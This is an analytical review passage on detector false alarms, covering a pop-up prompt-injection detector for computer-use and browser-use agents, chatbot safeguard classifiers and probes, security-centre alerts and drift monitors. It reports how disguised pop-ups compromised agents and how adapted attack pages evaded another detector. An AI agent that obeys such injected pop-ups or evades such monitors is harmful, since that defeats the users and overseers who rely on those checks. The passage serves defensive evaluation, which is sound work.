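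The detector WARD had stopped every attack on both computer-use and browser-use agents in tests with VPI-Bench, an older collection whose pop-ups openly state the harmful request. Zhang and colleagues built new attack pages whose pop-ups look like everyday website notices. They tested 180 pages on each of two agents: a computer-use agent, which sees only screenshots, and a browser-use agent, which also receives a list of the page's buttons and input fields. They ran each page three times and counted the agent as compromised if it completed the attacker's action before WARD raised an alarm. WARD missed nearly all of these attacks.

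Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD further on the attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the pop-ups' text with legitimate notices and removed the harmful action behind them. They also tested WARD on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench.

| Measure | Agent | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent was compromised | Computer-use | 91.5% | 0% |
| | Browser-use | 87.0% | 0% |
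| False alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups | Computer-use | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| | Browser-use | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups | Computer-use | 0% | 45.6% |
| | Browser-use | 0% | 42.1% |

The increases are far too large to be due to chance. The rates on the harmless versions correspond to 2 alarms in 180 checks before the update, and 70 and 138 afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the increase, but it probably occurred because the harmless pages shared most of their features with the attack pages. Both showed a familiar website behind a box with a short notice and a button. If the training data contained many attack pop-ups and few harmless ones, the detector could have fitted the data well simply by flagging every page with a pop-up. The VPI-Bench results support this explanation, because a detector that had learned only the wording of the new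 attacks should not have started flagging harmless pop-ups from another collection.

The retrained detector did not flag every pop-up, though, since it still let through 61% of the harmless versions for one agent and 23% for the other. Testing it on pages without pop-ups would show whether pop-ups are what triggers its alarms. The original WARD raised no alarms in 60 runs per agent on plain pages and pages with a cookie banner, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test for the retrained version.

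Adding harmless pop-ups to the training data would probably help, but only to a limited extent, because a genuine request to sign in again and a forged one can look identical in a screenshot. A detector that uses only the screenshot has to flag both or neither. To tell them apart, it would need more information, such as where the button leads.

If the agents encountered 10,000 pop-ups, ten of them attacks, the original detector would raise about 110 false alarms. The retrained one would raise about 3,900 with the computer-use agent and 7,700 with the browser-use agent. In the benchmark an alarm ends the run, so each false alarm would leave the user with an unfinished task. At this base rate, the update is worthwhile only if a compromised agent does at least 410 times as much harm as an interrupted task for the computer-use agent, or 870 times as much for the browser-use agent. That could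 well be true of an agent with access to a bank account, but the user of an agent that only compares hotel prices would probably be better off without the update.

The 0% is also a best case. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test pages out of the training data, and they report no attack adapted to the retrained detector. When SnapGuard, another detector in their study, protected the browser-use agent, fixed attack pages compromised the agent in 15.9% of runs and adapted pages did so in 80.6%.

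They also report no adjustment of the threshold after retraining, so part of the improvement may come from the detector raising more alarms. Resetting the threshold, as in *Rapid Response*, could have kept the false alarm rate at about 1%. The compromise rate would then have measured how much better the detector had become at telling attacks from harmless pages.

### Inputs that the old version handled

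An update can also make a model worse on particular inputs while improving its overall accuracy. Suppose the old version of a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 test inputs right and the new one gets 9,600. The new version may have corrected 100 errors and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 400 and made 300 new ones, some of them on road signs that cars had been classifying correctly for years. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so the operator has to compare the versions input by input to tell which occurred.

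One case of this kind in *ARIoTEDef* is not visible in the averages. With one of the three random seeds, the version after 20 rounds missed 26 of the 318 unaltered infections and the version after 40 rounds missed 104, so the later version missed at least 78 infections that the earlier one had caught. Averaged over all three seeds, the detection rate fell by less than four percentage points.

Such losses occur because a neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs. Changing them to fit a new attack can undo what the network had learned about older attacks or ordinary inputs. One remedy is to keep some old examples in the training data of every round. Another is to penalise the new version for errors on inputs that the old one got right. If $S$ is the set of those inputs, training minimises

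$$L_{\text{update}} + \mu\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} L(x)$$

where $L_{\text{update}}$ is the error on the new training data, $L(x)$ is the error on input $x$, and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. In robustness-congruent training, $S$ also includes attacked inputs, so that an update does not bring back an attack that the old version resisted. If $\mu$ is too large, the new version stays so close to the old one that it learns little about the new attack. The old version's labels also need checking, because an input that it got right only by a wrong label will preserve the mistake.

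### Detectors fitted to the old classifier

A detector that reads a classifier's activations may stop working when the operator replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* tested this by moving detectors between the image classifiers ResNet18, ResNet34 and MobileNetV2. The attacks targeted the classifier and the detector together, on three datasets of small images.

The old detectors did worse than guessing on the new classifiers, with an average AUC of 0.299 compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was only 0.444 even in the best case, a move from ResNet18 to the closely related ResNet34. An operator who kept the old detector would have flagged ordinary images more readily than attacked ones.

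The paper proposes keeping the main part of the old detector and training a small adapter for the new classifier. The adapter converts the new classifier's activations to the form that the old detector takes as input, using the old classifier's activations on the same image as a guide. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate, calculated from the average AUC in the same way as for Ptolemy.

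| Detector on the new classifier | Average AUC | AUC with 1% of the training data | Estimated detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector, unchanged | 0.299 | 0.299 | under 1% |
| New detector, trained from scratch | 0.840 | 0.789 | 41% |
| Old detector with adapter | 0.877 | 0.764 | 50% |

The adapter did better on average, but training from scratch did better when very little data was available. The adapter also requires the old classifier to keep running beside the new one, which roughly doubles the computation if the two are similar in size. That would be a serious drawback on an edge device. For many operators, an AUC gain of 0.037 will not justify the extra computation.

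These results don't include a false alarm rate, but the accuracy at a fixed threshold gives a rough idea of it. The adapted detector was right 70.8% of the time. If half of the test images were attacked and both kinds of error were equally common, it wrongly flagged about 29% of ordinary images.

These experiments replaced one network design with another. Retraining the same classifier on a few new examples should change its activations less, so the old detector may degrade less. The operator still has to measure the detector's performance after each update.

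### Tests before release

The experiments suggest several tests for a new version of the classifier, its detector or both:

1. **Ordinary inputs.** Measure the false alarm rate on recent inputs from the field that played no part in training. Reset the threshold first, and then measure the detection rate at the new threshold.
2. **Harmless inputs that resemble the attack.** For an attack that uses pop-ups, these are legitimate pop-ups. For a jailbreak, they are harmless prompts with a similar style or format.
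3. **New examples of the attack.** Make them from different originals than the training examples, since detection in *ARIoTEDef* was far lower when the attacker started from new infections.
4. **Older attacks.** Check that the new version still resists attacks from previous rounds.
5. **Input-by-input comparison.** List the inputs that the old version handled and the new one does not, and have someone look at the serious ones.
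6. **A fresh attack.** Let a test team attack the new version with full knowledge of the update, and record how long they need to evade it.
7. **The complete system.** Test the new classifier together with the detector that will monitor it.

The second test can be informative even if it is small. If a detector flags 38.9% of harmless pop-ups, testing it on 20 would produce about eight false alarms, and the chance of seeing none is below one in 10,000. An operator could therefore have found the problem with the retrained WARD in an afternoon.

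Small increases in a low false alarm rate are much harder to find. An operator needs roughly 24,000 ordinary inputs for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Few test collections are that large, but a busy service receives that many inputs within an hour. The operator can run the new version on live traffic without acting on its alarms, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their jailbreak cascade, and compare its alarms with the old version's.

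The operator can then release the update to a small share of users or devices first and keep the old version ready in case false alarms rise. Going back to the old version would also bring back its weakness to the new attack, so the operator needs to decide before the release how many false alarms would justify it.

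## False alarms in systems in use

Most public figures on detectors in daily use come from teams that guard computer networks and companies that run chatbots. Their detectors look for malicious activity or harmful requests, not for inputs altered to fool a classifier. The figures therefore show how alarms accumulate in practice, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often a detector of altered images would raise a false alarm.

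### A malicious-command detector on live data

Attackers often misuse programs that come with the operating system, such as a Windows certificate tool that can also download files. Antivirus software can't just block these programs, because the computer needs them. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained a separate model for each of 16 programs to recognise malicious commands by their wording. In tests, the models had an average precision of 99.8% and an average detection rate of 99.0%. They also caught all 83 malicious commands that Stamp ran on a test machine, while Windows Defender caught eight. However, some of the 83 came from the training data.

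Stamp then ran the models on a live stream of commands from many clients and got far more false alarms than expected. The paper doesn't report the number of false alarms, and it attributes the excess to the low base rate of malicious commands.

If half of the test data were malicious, the two averages in the test results imply a false alarm rate of roughly 0.24%, or 2,400 false alarms per million ordinary items. The rate per command may have been higher, because Stamp's data contain a separate entry for each word of a command, and each command gets the score of its highest-scoring word. If 0.24% is the rate per word and errors are independent, a ten-word command causes a false alarm 2.4% of the time.

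Stamp recommends filtering the model's detections, for example with a list of known harmless commands, and having analysts check the rest. Stamp would also accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks, which makes sense only if the analysts have time to check the alarms.

### What analysts count as a false alarm

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not. The researchers also interviewed 21 staff at seven centres. They reached participants through senior managers, so neither group was a random sample.

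The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Survey participants' numbers varied widely. One said that one in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

The interviews also showed that most of these "false positives" were what one participant called benign triggers, where the tool correctly finds what it was built to find but the activity is legitimate. A typical example is an alarm about an outdated version of Java that a company keeps on purpose. Badly written rules cause other false alarms. One company sold a table whose name matched a database command, and every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

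A detector of altered images would also flag alterations that aren't attacks. If a street artist covers a stop sign with stickers, a detector that flags the sign has worked as designed, although nobody is attacking the car. Better training would not remove such alarms, because the image doesn't show the artist's intention.

The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers may explain why studies disagree. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 security staff and found that they did not consider false positives a major problem. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) says this finding differs from those of most studies. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false alarms may well think that their tools raise few false alarms, even though they still have to look at the alerts from benign triggers.

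### Four years of alerts at one centre

The best measurement of analysts' workload comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois with more than 17,000 users. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed the 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022. They worked out the reasons for the 14.4 million alerts raised from December 2020 onwards.

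| Reason for the alert | Number of alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

Alarm precision here depends on whether failed attacks count as real attacks. About one alert in 13,000 was real if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% were if failed ones count too. Tests of evasion detectors have the same ambiguity, because an altered image may fail to fool the classifier.

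The 1,114 alerts came from only three successful attacks. One break-in, in which the attacker used a captured server to scan other machines and guess passwords, produced 1,101 of them, and the other two attacks produced 13. Without that break-in, only about one alert in 1.1 million would have belonged to a successful attack.

An automatic system handled 45% of the alerts by blocking the sender or taking a similar step. That left about 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine. At 12 alerts an hour, the rate in Erbacher's estimate, checking each one separately would take about 143 analysts working eight-hour shifts, so the team must have handled most of the alerts in bulk or not at all.

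Automatic blocking also produces false alarms. Benign triggers caused 39% of the automatically blocked alerts, by Yang and colleagues' figures. Some of these may have come from security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system. The counts do not show whether the blocks disrupted legitimate work.

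Despite all these alerts, the monitor missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners noticed two of these four, and other people or tools found the other two. In the noisy break-in, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., after the attacker had got in, and an analyst cut off the server at 7:11. In the 20 years of incident reports that Yang and colleagues studied, the centre discovered attacks most often between 8 and 10 a.m., although more attacks began outside working hours. This suggests that staff availability limited detection more than the number of alerts did.

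Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere. The centre runs an unusually open network, and the researchers had no access to alerts from individual computers. The monitor also applies predefined rules, whereas most evasion detectors are trained models.

### How well people judge alarms

Operators often rely on staff to separate real alarms from false ones, both to respond to attacks and to label data for retraining. In the field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed alarms from a security operations centre to 12 of its employees and asked whether each one indicated a genuine problem. The employees were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct reason.

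That is worse than the 95% assumed in the earlier example, in which a reviewer sorted 95 attacks and 1,000 false alarms for retraining. A reviewer who was right 83% of the time on both kinds would label 79 of the attacks and 170 of the false alarms as attacks, so 68% of the attack labels would be wrong instead of 36%. Keeping only the inputs that two independent reviewers both label as attacks would reduce this to about 31%.

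Several companies and research groups are trying to automate part of alert review. Analysts at managed security providers watch the networks of many customers and often know little about each customer's business. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) presents a system for these providers. According to *CORTEX* (2025), the system imitates analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones, and reported results for systems of this kind show a much lower workload with few missed threats. However, a system trained on analysts' decisions can also repeat their mistakes.

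*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports another objection, that such tools only deal with bad alerts after the detection rules have produced them. More specific rules would prevent some of those alerts, but engineers have a reason to keep rules broad. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) explains that broad rules miss fewer threats, though analysts become fatigued because they can't keep up with the alerts.

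### Refusals and computing costs on chatbots

Chatbot companies have published some of the most detailed figures on false alarms in live traffic. Their safeguards are only partly comparable with detectors of altered images, because they flag dangerous content, such as requests for help with chemical weapons, even when it is plainly worded. An altered stop sign contains nothing harmful in itself, so a detector has to look for the alteration. A false alarm is also less serious in a chat, because the user can rephrase the question.

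Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* paper tested its safeguards on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The safeguards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. Because that count is small, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The safeguards also increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

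The later cascade flagged 0.05% of live traffic, down from 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older type of system, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, it flagged only 0.073%. Most of the drop must therefore have come from differences other than the cascade design, such as the thresholds, the training data or the traffic.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, describes the 0.05% as harmless queries that the system refused during a month of traffic. But the figure may include real attacks, and the system's flags did not block any answers during the trial.

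The cascade design did greatly reduce the computing cost. In the version with two language models, the first model cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second model costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for 77% of this compute because it runs on every exchange. Reducing the second model's compute would therefore have saved little. The version with a probe as its first stage saved much more, because a probe reads activations the chatbot has already computed.

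*Exstill* reports Anthropic's estimate that the resulting system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0. This agrees with the relative compute figures given earlier. If a system with a relative compute of 100 adds 23.7%, one with a relative compute of 3.5 should add about 0.8%.

Google DeepMind also uses probes in the public version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that monitoring every request with a comparably capable language model could double the cost, while their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers. They report false alarm rates from test sets that included real user traffic with personal details removed, not from the deployed system.

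The cascade reportedly sends 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and costs a fiftieth as much as sending all of them. Sending 8% should cost about a twelfth as much. The two published figures probably describe different settings, or else the requests passed on were much shorter than average.

OpenAI also uses small classifiers to choose what its slower Safety Reasoner should examine. According to *Exstill*, the company sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner separately from the chatbot's response so that users don't have to wait, so a user may read a harmful answer before the check finishes. For its model Astra, OpenAI also monitors all requests in which the model uses tools, to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI says this monitoring takes significant computing power.

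### Repeated checks on unchanged data

Operators also monitor whether the data reaching a model have changed, since a detector's threshold may no longer suit the new data. These monitors raise false alarms too. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how many they raised in a simulation of data drift (gradual change in ordinary data). The study did not include attacks or a system in use.

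Singh took about 30,000 census records with 14 features, such as age, and simulated 30 days of monitoring. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same records, so every alarm was false. The table shows the number of days with a false alarm, averaged over five repetitions.

| Records per day | Population stability index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
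| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The population stability index (PSI) sorts the values of a feature into ten bins. If $p_i$ is the share of the original data in bin $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of today's batch, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Singh used the common PSI alarm limit of 0.2. But small batches differ from the original data by chance, and with $n$ records this alone gives an average PSI of roughly $9/n$. For 50 records the average is 0.18, which is so close to the limit that with 14 features to check, at least one is likely to exceed it. For 300 records the average is only 0.03.

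The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions and takes the batch size into account, did much better, and even raised fewer false alarms than it should have. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run once a day, gives a false alarm on 1.5 days out of 30 on average. If it checks 14 independent features separately, at least one gives a false alarm on about 15 of the 30 days.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of tests. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it. The software may have applied it in both cases. The paper's corrected limit of 0.007 is also wrong for 14 features, since 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. The experiment is therefore good evidence about batch size but not about the correction.

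A monitor can also raise few alarms because it detects very little. Singh raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years and checked 200 records a day. At the largest shift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift and PSI on 84%. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, had almost no false alarms but missed the shift every day.

### How often evasion attacks occur

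To predict alarm precision, an operator needs to know the base rate of evasion attacks, but there is little evidence on it. The phishing-page study described earlier covered only inputs on which the classifier had low confidence, so it does not give the share of adversarial examples among all inputs. The failed attacks that Yang and colleagues counted don't help either, because nearly all of them were network scans, not inputs altered to fool a trained model.

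A survey of companies that finds few evasion attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because companies can't report attacks they don't detect. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

The remaining evidence is mostly individual cases. *Combinatorial Boosting of Classifiers for Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2021), for example, cites a July 2019 report by Ashkenazy and Zini about Cylance, an antivirus product that used a trained model to recognise malware. The two had found a way to make the product accept malicious files. BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, replied that the method bypassed one component under certain circumstances, not the whole product. It first corrected the scoring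 on its own servers and then prepared an update for the software on customers' computers.

The case shows that evasion can work against a commercial product, but not how often attackers try it. It also illustrates a risk of urgent updates. If an updated antivirus model misclassifies a common program as malware, it can block that program for many customers at once.

### Costs without figures

Operators can count staff hours, refused requests and computation. The evidence for other costs of false alarms is mostly indirect.

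People who see many false alarms are thought to become worse at recognising real ones, and some laboratory evidence supports this. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which two groups practised on simulated alarms. For one group, 52% of the practice alarms were real; for the other, 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had practised with more real alarms found more of the threats and mistook fewer harmless alarms for threats.

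False alarms may also make people ignore or disable a detector. Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of the 2013 theft of customers' credit card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool recognised the malware, and one security team passed the alarm to another, which did nothing. Staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the second team may have distrusted the alarm, but the events don't prove this.

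Studies also link burnout among security staff to false alarms, heavy workloads and poor support from managers, according to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports similar complaints from a Vectra survey of hundreds of security professionals. Vectra sells threat-detection products, so it has an interest in showing that existing tools are inadequate. Neither source shows how much burnout a lower false alarm rate would prevent.

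A chatbot's refusal rate does not show whether users rephrased the question, gave up or moved to another service after a refusal. Refusing a homework question may cost the company almost nothing, but repeated refusals could drive away a chemist who uses the chatbot every day.

For cars, even the number of false alarms is unknown. To estimate the danger of unnecessary stops, an operator would need to know how many false alarms a detector raises per hour of driving, how many of them make the car stop, and how often such a stop causes an accident. Tests of the image detectors described earlier used collections of images, which provide none of these figures.
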